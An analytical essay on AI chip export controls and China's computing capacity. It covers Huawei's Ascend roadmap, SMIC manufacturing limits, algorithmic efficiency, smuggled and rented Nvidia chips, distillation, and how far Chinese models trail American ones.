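The 950PR stretches Huawei's supply of HBM. It has the same processor dies as the 950DT, but its memory delivers 1.6 terabytes per second instead of 4. In photographs, the memory appears to sit too far from the processor to be HBM. Huawei sells the 950PR for prefill, where slow memory matters less, and can save its HBM for the 950DT, which handles decode.

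When memory is the limit, a 950PR would decode at most 40% as fast as a 950DT, and reinforcement learning involves a lot of decode. A data centre with plenty of 950PRs and few 950DTs could process prompts faster than it could answer them. According to Epoch AI, the memory figures in Huawei's roadmap to 2029 show no plan to rely on memory like the 950PR's again, but Huawei has since announced a 960PR for 2027, which may use it.

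### More silicon per chip and repeated exposure

Huawei plans to quadruple the computing power of its chips from the Ascend 950 to the Ascend 970, due in 2028. SMIC's next manufacturing process will probably fit only about 20% more transistors into the same area. If nothing else improved, each chip would need about 3.3 times as much silicon (4 ÷ 1.2), so Epoch AI describes Huawei's roadmap as largely a packaging roadmap.

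Joining several dies in one package avoids the low yield of a single huge die, and Chinese firms have decades of experience in packaging. But each added part makes the package more likely to fail. If each part had a 99% chance of being attached correctly, about 90% of packages with 10 parts would work, but only about 82% of those with 20. A failed package can waste good processor dies and scarce HBM along with the faulty part. Nvidia is also enlarging its packages, and it fills them with denser silicon.

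SMIC makes up for its lack of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines with multipatterning. Its older machines use deep-ultraviolet light, whose wavelength is too long to print the finest patterns in one pass. SMIC splits each of these patterns into several coarser ones and prints them one after another in the same layer. With this method, SMIC has reached 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half the density of the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin.

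Each extra pass takes up machine time and has to line up almost perfectly with the last, so the factory makes fewer wafers, and those wafers have more defects. Blablová and Rahman cite reports that fewer than half of SMIC's 7-nanometre dies work, compared with 90% at TSMC. The chips also use more energy. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) describes an examination of a Huawei phone chip made on SMIC's latest process, which found denser transistors but still a significant efficiency gap. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines before 2030, and thinks TSMC's best process will stay about twice as dense as SMIC's until then.

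### Stacked logic

Huawei's long-term plan is to stack logic vertically. In May, Huawei (2026) announced LogicFolding, a technique for splitting a block of logic between two stacked layers of silicon. Hybrid bonding joins the layers' copper pads directly, which allows far more connections than the solder bumps in HBM. Stacking fits more transistors above each square millimetre, and some signals travel a short distance between layers instead of along a long wire across the chip.

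The first folded chip, a phone processor that Huawei planned for autumn 2026, has 238 million transistors per square millimetre, up from 155 million in the chip before it. Huawei also reports a 41% cut in power and a 13% higher top speed, but the chip can't achieve both at once. Epoch AI points out that Huawei measured the power saving at a lower speed and voltage.

Heat is an obvious problem, since the same area now holds two layers that both produce it. Global Times' *Huawei paper reveals denser Kirin 2026 chip consumes less energy* describes an early folded signal processor that used 25% less power in 40% less area. Its power per unit of area therefore changed by a factor of

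$$\frac{0.75}{0.60} = 1.25$$

so each square millimetre gave off about a quarter more heat. Huawei says a later version runs cooler per square millimetre than the original flat design. But a phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts and an AI chip hundreds.

Yield is a bigger obstacle for AI chips than for phone chips. At the earlier example's 70% yield, bonding two untested phone dies would give a working pair about half the time. For two dies of 800 square millimetres, close to the largest a machine can print, the chance would be less than 2%, even if every bond worked. Manufacturers can avoid part of this loss by bonding only dies that pass testing. TechInsights' *Huawei's Strategic Assault on Moore's Law* finds little new in Huawei's idea and lists cost, heat and chip-design software among the difficulties.

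Huawei will stack logic in phone chips for several years before doing so in AI chips, starting with the Ascend 990 around 2030. It aims for 400 million transistors per square millimetre in 2031, a density it compares to a 1.4-nanometre process. Two layers as dense as its last single-layer phone chip would hold at most 310 million, so Huawei will need a denser process, a third layer or both. China can freely import most of the machines for bonding two layers, but US controls cover some of the machines that make the vertical connections a third layer would need. Nvidia will reportedly stack logic in 2028 on a 1.6-nanometre process, with over 500 million transistors per square millimetre.

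### What Huawei says about its own supply

Huawei's executives agree that supply is the problem. When reporters asked Xu in September 2026 how Huawei would persuade labs to train on Ascend, he said production capacity mattered more than persuasion, according to 凤凰网. He said Huawei couldn't meet demand even within China, so it had no plans to expand broadly abroad. He expected supply to catch up with demand worldwide in about 2029 and perhaps later in China.

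Orders for Huawei's Ascend 950DT support Xu's claim of a shortage. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of the chips in one data centre, half the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. However, a seller can use talk of shortages to justify higher prices, and Huawei has raised the 950DT's price by 60%, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*.

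Xu also said that, by Huawei's data, Ascend had passed Nvidia's share of the Chinese market, though he admitted that Nvidia's share was hard to measure. The claim is plausible for legal sales, since Jensen Huang was putting Nvidia's share at zero by May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia's departure therefore explains much of Huawei's lead, and market share doesn't include any Nvidia chips that Chinese firms smuggle in or rent abroad.

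### Whether the controls hasten their own failure

Some critics think this protected market will eventually defeat the controls. With Nvidia gone, Chinese customers have to buy from Chinese chipmakers, which can spend the money on new factories and better machines. In Pak's *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*, Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, says these companies now "have the whole Chinese market". Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has even thanked President Trump, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*.

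Nvidia's share of the market fell from about 90% before the controls to about 50% by May 2025, according to figures that Blablová and Rahman cite. Huawei expected its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026.

Investment has grown as well. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei spent almost nothing on chipmaking machines in 2022 and $7.3 billion in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. SMIC's profit more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026, and over 90% of its revenue came from China, according to Global Times' *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*. CXMT raised 57.9 billion yuan ($8.6 billion) in its July share listing, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs*, although CXMT's money comes mainly from ordinary memory, which is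 in short supply everywhere.

The usual reply is that China wanted to make its own chips anyway, and the dates support this. Blablová and Rahman note that the government's 2017 plan for AI named hardware as a weak point, and that heavy state investment followed. CXMT had reportedly begun mass-producing HBM2, an older type of HBM, by August 2024, four months before the United States restricted HBM. In Global Times' *China's chip push gains momentum*, the Chinese economist Liu Gang credits long-term research and government support for the industry's progress, though Global Times is a state newspaper and has reason to credit Chinese policy.

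The controls didn't create China's goal, but Huawei's sudden spending on machines suggests that they sped up China's pursuit of it. That spending isn't purely an effect of the 2022 rules, because sanctions aimed at Huawei had already cut it off from TSMC in 2020.

A faster effort should produce earlier results, and the record so far is mixed. The memory maker CXMT reached HBM2 about two years earlier than expected and started small-scale production of HBM3E about two years after its Korean rivals. Huawei has brought its Ascend 960DT chip forward by nine months. But SMIC's best process is still in the 7-nanometre class. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment recently showed a model of a new lithography machine, but it is a "dry" machine, which is simpler than the immersion machines used for 7-nanometre chips. Progress has been faster where Chinese firms could still buy most of the equipment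 they needed.

The argument also treats two kinds of control as one. Banning Nvidia's sales gives Huawei customers, while restrictions on machines and HBM limit how many it can serve. As long as Huawei sells every chip it can make, extra demand raises its prices and profits but not its immediate output. For the same reason, letting Nvidia back in would take few sales from Huawei in the short run but greatly increase China's computing power. McGuire considers a case in which Nvidia sells China 3 million H200s in a year. By Epoch AI's figures, those chips would have more than three times the computing power of all the chips Huawei makes in 2026.

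The protected market matters more for the factories Chinese firms are planning now, since their owners need to believe they will still have customers in 2029 or 2030. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, expects the supply of AI memory to roughly match demand after mid-2028 but computing chips to stay scarce, according to Global Times. If Zhao and Xu are right, Huawei won't have to compete with Nvidia for customers until about the end of the decade, whatever Washington allows Nvidia to sell.

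## Whether gains in efficiency close the gap or help both sides

McGuire's formula multiplies the number of chips by the performance of each, but a lab's results also depend on its algorithms. With better algorithms, a lab can train an equally good model using fewer operations, so a shortage of chips might stop mattering if algorithms improved fast enough. Amodei objected in 2025 that the side with more chips can use the same algorithms.

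### Effective compute

Effective compute combines the two. It is physical compute, *C*, multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, *A*:

$$E = A \times C$$

*C* is a number of operations, and *A* is the efficiency of a lab's methods relative to some fixed older method. If a new technique lets a lab train an equally good model with half the operations, *A* doubles.

Suppose an American lab has eight times as much compute as a Chinese one, and both use the same methods. Then

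$$\frac{E_{\text{US}}}{E_{\text{China}}} = \frac{A \times 8C}{A \times C} = 8$$

If efficiency now rises sixfold for both labs, *A* still cancels out and the ratio stays at 8. But the Chinese lab has gone from 1 unit of effective compute to 6, close to the 8 that the American lab started with. It will soon be able to train the model that only the American lab could train before, while the American lab trains a better one.

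*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes an access effect from a performance effect. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, and the developer with the largest budget gets the best one. The paper adapts both ideas from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied them to training data. One of its examples is GPT-3, which cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

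In this model, hardware converts money into operations, and algorithms convert operations into performance. Export controls mean that Chinese buyers get fewer operations for the same money, but they don't change how much performance algorithms get from each operation.

Pilz and colleagues expect the biggest spenders to keep discovering new capabilities first, with some exceptions. Where performance has a ceiling, as in reading handwritten digits, the leader can't keep improving and others catch up. Where rivals compete directly, even a small lead can bring large rewards. If a government fears a particular ability, such as finding flaws in software, the controls only give it time to prepare, because everyone eventually gains that ability through the access effect.

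### How long a shortfall lasts

The amount of time depends on how fast algorithms improve. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study behind many later figures, put the gain at roughly threefold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about sixfold. They first combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model. They then assumed that the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

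$$\text{capability} = k \log(\text{compute}) + b$$

The slope *k* says how much extra compute helps when the methods stay the same. They estimated it at 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. The remaining term, *b*, rises as methods improve, and among leading models it rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed score therefore fell each year by a factor of

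$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

At that rate, a lab with an 8-fold shortfall in compute needs log 8 / log 6, or about 1.2 years, of algorithmic progress to reach what its rival can do today. A 25-fold shortfall takes about 1.8 years. (By Epoch AI's estimate, Nvidia's output in 2026 is about 26 times Huawei's, though a leading Chinese lab's own shortfall may be much smaller.)

These numbers are illustrative and sensitive to the choice of models. The annual gain could be anywhere from 1 to 50 times, depending on which Llama family the slope comes from. When Ho and colleagues followed the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones, their central estimate rose to ninefold.

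| Efficiency gain per year | Years to make up an 8-fold shortfall | Years to make up a 25-fold shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 6-fold | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 9-fold | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 50-fold | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The illustration also assumes that:

- The weaker lab gets no additional compute.
- Both labs have the same algorithms at the same time.
- A new method helps by the same factor at every scale.
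- Efficiency improves at the same rate however much compute researchers have for experiments.
- Training compute and algorithms together determine how good a model is.

The first assumption matters a great deal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth of compute in the largest training runs at about fivefold a year. If the weaker lab's compute also grows fivefold, its effective compute rises 30-fold a year, and it makes up an 8-fold shortfall in about seven months. If only its rival's compute grows at that rate, the shortfall becomes 40-fold after a year, and the delay grows from 1.2 years to 2.1. The controls therefore have a much larger effect if they stop Chinese labs' compute from growing than if they only keep it smaller.

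### Which methods spread

Chinese methods reach American labs easily because DeepSeek and others publish them. Nvidia has built DeepSeek's communication code into its own training software. American labs share less in return. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied research at Anthropic in 2026, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that explaining the causes of the company's progress might give others a roadmap.

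OpenAI has been somewhat more open. Its paper *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports how well its models predict text, even though this shows competitors where the company stands. The scores are much less useful to competitors than the methods behind them would be.

If the two sides' methods differ, *A* no longer cancels out:

$$\frac{E_{\text{US}}}{E_{\text{China}}} = \frac{A_{\text{US}}}{A_{\text{China}}} \times \frac{C_{\text{US}}}{C_{\text{China}}}$$

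An unpublished method that triples efficiency would turn an 8-fold shortfall in chips into a 24-fold shortfall in effective compute, and lengthen the delay from 1.2 years to 1.8. Such a gain is plausible. Vladimir Nesov, replying in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), guesses that new methods tripled what Anthropic gets from its pre-training compute in 2026.

Secrets don't always last, though. OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained it. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1 along with a description of its method. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth as much as ten times the pre-training compute. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, that would be a lead of more than 15 months. OpenAI's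 lead lasted four months after it announced o1, but outsiders don't know how long it had been using the method before then. Knowing that a method works helps rivals catch up by saving them much of the search, and they can also train their models on a better model's answers.

The exchange favours the Americans, but both sides benefit from it. A Chinese lab that keeps publishing its discoveries can't expect them to close the gap, because they make both sides more efficient.

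### Gains that need scale

Even a published method may help a large lab more than a small one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by breaking down the past decade's improvements. On a small model, changes such as better activation functions and optimisers together improved training efficiency less than tenfold. Replacing the LSTM, an older kind of network, with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, made training 7.9 times as efficient at one level of error and 29 times as efficient at a lower level, which takes more compute to reach. Extrapolated to a typical large training run of 2023, the gain was 352-fold.

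A better rule for balancing model size against the amount of text added a factor of 3.7 at that scale. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the total gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct, measured in logarithms. They conclude that developers with more compute have benefited more from algorithmic progress, and that limits on compute could slow it substantially.

That supports the controls less strongly than it seems to. The experiments used Transformers of at most 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold figure is a very long extrapolation. Both changes are also old and public, and DeepSeek got the full benefit of them because it trained V3 with about 250 times as many operations as the 2023 run used for the extrapolation. The important question now is whether newer methods depend on scale in the same way, but the study stops in 2023.

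The size of the effect would depend on how steeply a method's benefit rises. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which mixture-of-experts models are 1.1 times as efficient as dense ones at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times at 10²⁵. If the benefit rises smoothly in between, a lab with eight times as much compute gains about 26% more from the method:

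$$\left(\frac{4}{1.1}\right)^{\log_{10} 8 \,/\, 5} \approx 1.26$$

One such method would widen the 8-fold shortfall to about 10-fold, adding only a little over a month to the delay. Five in a row would widen the shortfall to about 26-fold.

Finding these methods may be harder than using them. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found that methods that depend on scale did nothing for a small model or made it slightly worse, while the others helped at every size tested. A lab that could only run small experiments would have rejected the scale-dependent methods. Publication helps the side with less compute, because a lab can read about a method that works at large scale instead of having to discover it. As American labs publish less, Chinese labs need compute to discover more of these methods themselves.

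### What DeepSeek-V3's price leaves out

The best-known evidence that efficiency can overcome a shortage of chips is DeepSeek's estimate that training V3 cost $5.576 million, far below the billions that American companies were spending on AI. DeepSeek multiplied the 2.788 million H800-hours that training took by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour per chip.

The figure covers the final training run, including post-training. DeepSeek stated in the same report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments with designs, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and counts the chips at an assumed rental price. Buying 2,048 chips at an assumed $30,000 each would cost about $61 million, before servers and networking.

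People who compared the $5.6 million with an American company's whole budget were therefore comparing one training run with years of research, data centres and service to users. It is fairer to compare it with other training runs. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train its largest Llama 3 model, more than eleven times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 did better than the Llama model on most benchmarks.

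V3 was a real advance over Llama in efficiency, though part of the difference comes from Meta's decision to build a dense model because it was simpler to train. The cost DeepSeek reported is also about right for a developer who copies V3, because the copier can skip the experiments. This is the access effect, and American developers can benefit from it too. DeepSeek left out the cost of finding the design, which is the part that a shortage of chips affects most.

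### Whether scarcity produces better methods

Efficiency could still favour China in one way, if scarcity makes engineers more inventive. DeepSeek's record gives this some support, since slow links clearly made its engineers work harder on communication between chips. But the limit on how many nodes each token could be sent to was probably a workaround, and DeepSeek later dropped it. The methods it kept are useful on any hardware, so engineers with better chips also had reasons to develop them.

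Labs with far more compute have also become much more efficient. McCandlish said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI models' error in predicting code has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

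This evidence shows that a lab with plenty of chips can still improve quickly. It doesn't rule out some benefit from scarcity, since nobody has measured how fast Chinese labs' efficiency would have grown without the controls. Scarcity probably changes which problems engineers work on more than how fast they solve them.

### Anthropic's account of 2026

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, argued in the December 2026 post *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A developer might even stay at the frontier without exceeding that number in any single run, according to 机器之心's Chinese report on the post, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

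A run of 10²⁶ operations is about 30 times as large as V3's. At 40% of peak speed, it would take about 29,000 H100s 100 days. Huawei's cluster of 256,000 chips, which has the same peak speed as 129,000 H100s, could finish it in about three weeks at the same utilisation. It would take one to two months at the utilisation achieved in training Pangu Ultra MoE, which was 30% by Huawei's count and about 15% by the rule of six operations per parameter. A Chinese lab could therefore do a run of this size if it can get most of such a cluster to itself.

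The word "most" allows exceptions, and Nesov points out that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models having used more than 10²⁶ operations. The limit includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN notes, so Anthropic hasn't simply moved the work into a stage that isn't counted.

This account weakens one argument for the controls. Amodei had expected the most capable AI to need millions of chips, and Harithas expected China to fall behind once a single model needed that many. If algorithms can keep training runs this small, models may need that many chips later than the two expected, or never.

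But Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. 机器之心 explains that labs still need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. If so, compute is still just as important, but its use has shifted from the final run to the research that makes that run more efficient. A Chinese lab could have enough compute for the 10²⁶ operations and still not get Anthropic's results, because it wouldn't have Anthropic's algorithms or the additional compute needed to find equally good ones.

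Anthropic supports export controls, so it has an interest in saying that compute still matters. It has no such interest in admitting that its training runs are small, which makes that part of the account more convincing. METR's findings, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also support that part. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason. It attributed most of the acceleration at the time of the study to Anthropic's use of AI in research.

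AI that does research also runs on chips. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. The heaviest tenth used at least $23,000. When AI does more of the research, a lab with more chips can get more research done, so *A* starts to depend on *C*. The illustration's fourth assumption, that efficiency improves at the same rate however much compute researchers have, therefore looks increasingly doubtful.

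No one knows how strongly gains in efficiency depend on compute for experiments. METR saw no sign that a shortage of it would hold Anthropic back over the following year, but Anthropic has a great deal of compute, so this is weak evidence about a lab with a tenth as much.

### Why cheaper tokens don't reduce the demand for chips

The compute a lab needs for inference is the number of tokens it produces multiplied by the compute per token. Better algorithms reduce the compute per token but tend to increase the number of tokens. If each token takes a sixth of the compute, but a reasoning model writes ten times as many tokens per answer and twice as many people use it, the lab needs more than three times as many chips.

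Longer answers and reinforcement learning are both worth the extra computation because they make the model better. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on a broad index of capabilities. It also reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had the same pre-training error, while their scores on the index rose from 130 to 140.5. In both cases nearly all of the improvement came after pre-training.

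That improvement takes many tokens. Suppose a model of V3's size makes 64 attempts at each of a million tasks, using 20,000 tokens per attempt, for a total of 1.28 trillion tokens. Generating them at the speed at which DeepSeek's H800s serve users would take about 190,000 chip-hours, and training on them at V3's training speed would take another 230,000. Together, these are a sixth of the chip-hours V3's pre-training took and about 85 times what its post-training took.

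If a new method halves the computing power each attempt needs, a lab in a race will let the model make twice as many attempts, as long as more attempts still produce a better model. A lab with few chips has the same incentive, but it has to take the chips from its experiments or its users. In November 2026, DeepSeek reportedly limited its chatbot to prioritize training.

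## How much Chinese progress rests on Nvidia chips obtained despite the controls

A good Chinese model is evidence that engineering can make up for the controls only if the controls limited the lab that built it. Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) counts 22 notable models built entirely in China up to 2025, of which only two were trained on Chinese chips, by the developers' own accounts. Some of the other 20 may still be good evidence for engineering, since labs could legally buy the A800, H800 and H20. Newer models are more doubtful evidence. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* (November 2026) cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, who found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese labs. Those labs could only have rented the chips abroad or used smuggled ones.

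### Where the computing power comes from

In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up the chips from each source:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16% |
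| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

The first two rows rest largely on company reports and Epoch AI's sales data. The other two come from simulations that pick a random value for each unknown quantity from a plausible range, repeat this many thousands of times, and record the spread of the totals. These estimates can change substantially with new evidence. For example, news of a single American criminal case raised the median estimate of chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents.

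A second ChinaTalk analyst worked backwards from what Chinese labs would need to train and serve their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two analysts compared results only afterwards, but their ranges are so wide that such close agreement is partly luck.

In October 2026, a later estimate by IFP put China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, about a million of them rented, according to ServerNews. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* gives IFP's shares as nearly a quarter rented and a further fifth smuggled. Together, rented and smuggled chips make up a little under half of the total by IFP's estimate, compared with 52% by ChinaTalk's April count.

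ChinaTalk has since revised its model. In November it estimated that rented chips made up about a fifth of China's total, or 1.2 million H100-equivalents, which implies a total of around 6 million. The two organisations' estimates are fairly close for rented chips but differ more for the rest.

H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic speed, so they understate the value of the chips China bought legally. ChinaTalk counts China's 1.5 million H20s as about 224,000 H100s, but together they can read memory as fast as 1.8 million H100s. Answering users depends heavily on memory speed, so the legal purchases matter much more for that work than their 16% share of H100-equivalents suggests.

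Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators to China in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei shipped 572,000, according to figures from the research firm IDC in *Доля Nvidia на китайском рынке ИИ-ускорителей рухнула до 34%* (2026). These figures are hard to reconcile with Huang's statement that Nvidia's share had fallen to zero, or with Xu's that Ascend had overtaken Nvidia. Graphics cards may explain part of the discrepancy. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that Chinese firms bought more than a million of Nvidia's gaming and design cards this year to use for AI, because these fall just below the US limits. IDC also counts chips rather than computing power, so its figures don't show which company supplied more computing power.

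The United States has allowed H200 exports to China case by case since January, but the chips seem to have added little to Chinese progress so far. China has in effect blocked them to make companies buy domestic chips, though Hindustan Times reports that a large number of H200s are in Hong Kong and could still trickle in.

### How Epoch AI counts smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of the computing power in the country, and the top of the range would be more than half.

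The researchers estimated the same quantity from both ends of the trade. At the export end, they added up the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for 90% of that total. The researchers reduced it because courts haven't ruled on many of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. They then increased it to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that between 10 and 80% of smuggling is detected, with a median of 25%. This gave an estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

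The estimate from the Chinese end was 700,000 chips. It multiplied the number of sellers that journalists had found by the number of chips a seller might handle in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who don't use such sellers. The two estimates support each other only weakly, because some of the same chips may appear in both and each range is wide enough to overlap with a very different estimate.

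Epoch AI's figure is higher than ChinaTalk's 452,000 mainly because Epoch assumes smugglers brought in better chips. Epoch estimates that smuggling tripled from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, when about half of the smuggled chips were Blackwells. A fifth of IFP's October total would be about 900,000, which is plausible after most of another year of smuggling.

Smuggled chips may be less useful for training than one would expect from these numbers. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia wouldn't service a large cluster of them, and it's unclear how well other engineers could repair one. But demand is still strong. Expansión cites a Financial Times report that by July 2026, black-market prices had doubled within a few months.

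### Why rented chips matter more than their share

Chinese labs seem able to use chips rented abroad for large-scale training, although ChinaTalk wrote in April that delays over long distances probably prevented it. Almost all the traffic in a training run stays inside the data centre, and only the training data has to go in and the finished model come out. 80,000 Hours describes four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia in 2025 with their training data on hard drives, to train a model on about 300 rented servers. At eight chips per server, that is a slightly larger cluster than the one DeepSeek used for V3.

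By November, ChinaTalk had changed its view. It now estimates that rented clusters supply a third of the computing power China can use to train its most advanced models, because rented chips are in much larger clusters than most Chinese-made ones. It compares the amount, 1.2 million H100-equivalents, with what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Most of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI has traced to Chinese tenants is at three sites in Johor, in southern Malaysia.

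ServerNews reports that IFP also expected the rented share to grow, with China's total rising from 4.6 million to 8.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 and the rented part rising from 1 million to 2.8 million. Renting would account for more than 40% of the total increase.

### How far Chinese models are behind

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines many benchmarks in its Intelligence Index. In late November 2026 the best public model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 and the best Chinese one, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Part of that gap comes from tests recently added to the index, on which Chinese models do somewhat worse.

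The gap is easier to interpret as a length of time. Epoch AI put Zhipu's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and IFP's average over dozens of tests is six and a half months. In September, Mozilla had estimated a gap of three to six months for models whose developers release the parameters for free, which include most Chinese models. Tom's Hardware reports that the lag could now grow to nine months.

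A lag of six or seven months is surprisingly short for a country with so few chips. IFP estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China and that this gap alone should put Chinese models about 13 months behind.

### What training on American models' answers explains

IFP attributes the difference mainly to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models, and some companies sell tools for it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) uses the term "adversarial distillation" for large-scale copying through unauthorised access to American models on behalf of a foreign adversary.

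Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and others, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. If we assume an exchange averages 2,000 tokens, that is 400 billion tokens, or under 3% of the text on which DeepSeek pre-trained V3. But it is a great deal for post-training, where a small amount of good material can change a model's behaviour. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution similarly expects measures against distillation to slow the smaller updates between flagship models, and limits on renting computing power overseas to slow the large pre-training runs behind the flagships.

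Moonshot denies that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 and credits changes to the model's architecture. But evidence that Chinese developers use the technique comes from journalists as well as American rivals. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements and concluded that Chinese models learn from the answers of ChatGPT and other American models, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*.

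How much it helps is harder to establish. IFP estimates that distillation closes about half the gap, as if Chinese labs had four times as many chips. For a fourfold increase in chips to be worth 6.5 months, effective compute has to grow each year by a factor of

$$4^{12/6.5} \approx 13$$

This is close to the nearly fourteenfold growth implied by the figures Allen cites. At that rate, a 16-fold shortfall means a lag exactly twice as long, which is IFP's 13 months. The figure for distillation therefore seems to be the lag predicted from the chip numbers minus the lag measured in the tests. If so, it also includes everything else that helps Chinese labs, including good engineering.

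The remainder also depends heavily on the assumed rate of progress. If effective compute grows 30-fold a year, as the faster estimates of algorithmic progress suggest, a 16-fold shortfall equals a little under ten months of progress. Only about three months would then need another explanation.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates, nearly as IFP does, that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they didn't follow American labs so closely. It calls following this closely "drafting", a term from cycling. Besides distilling, a lab just behind the leader can copy methods that already work, buy the same training tasks for less, read what researchers publish, and pick up ideas that leak or that spies steal.

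That is a more convincing account of the gap, and it fits OpenAI's short lead in reasoning models. It also implies that a Chinese lab that depends on following the leader can come close but can't overtake it. Anthropic lists talent first among the reasons Chinese models are close, ahead of export-control loopholes and distillation. It wants tighter rules on both of those, so it has no reason to exaggerate the role of talent.

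### The November 2026 rule on renting

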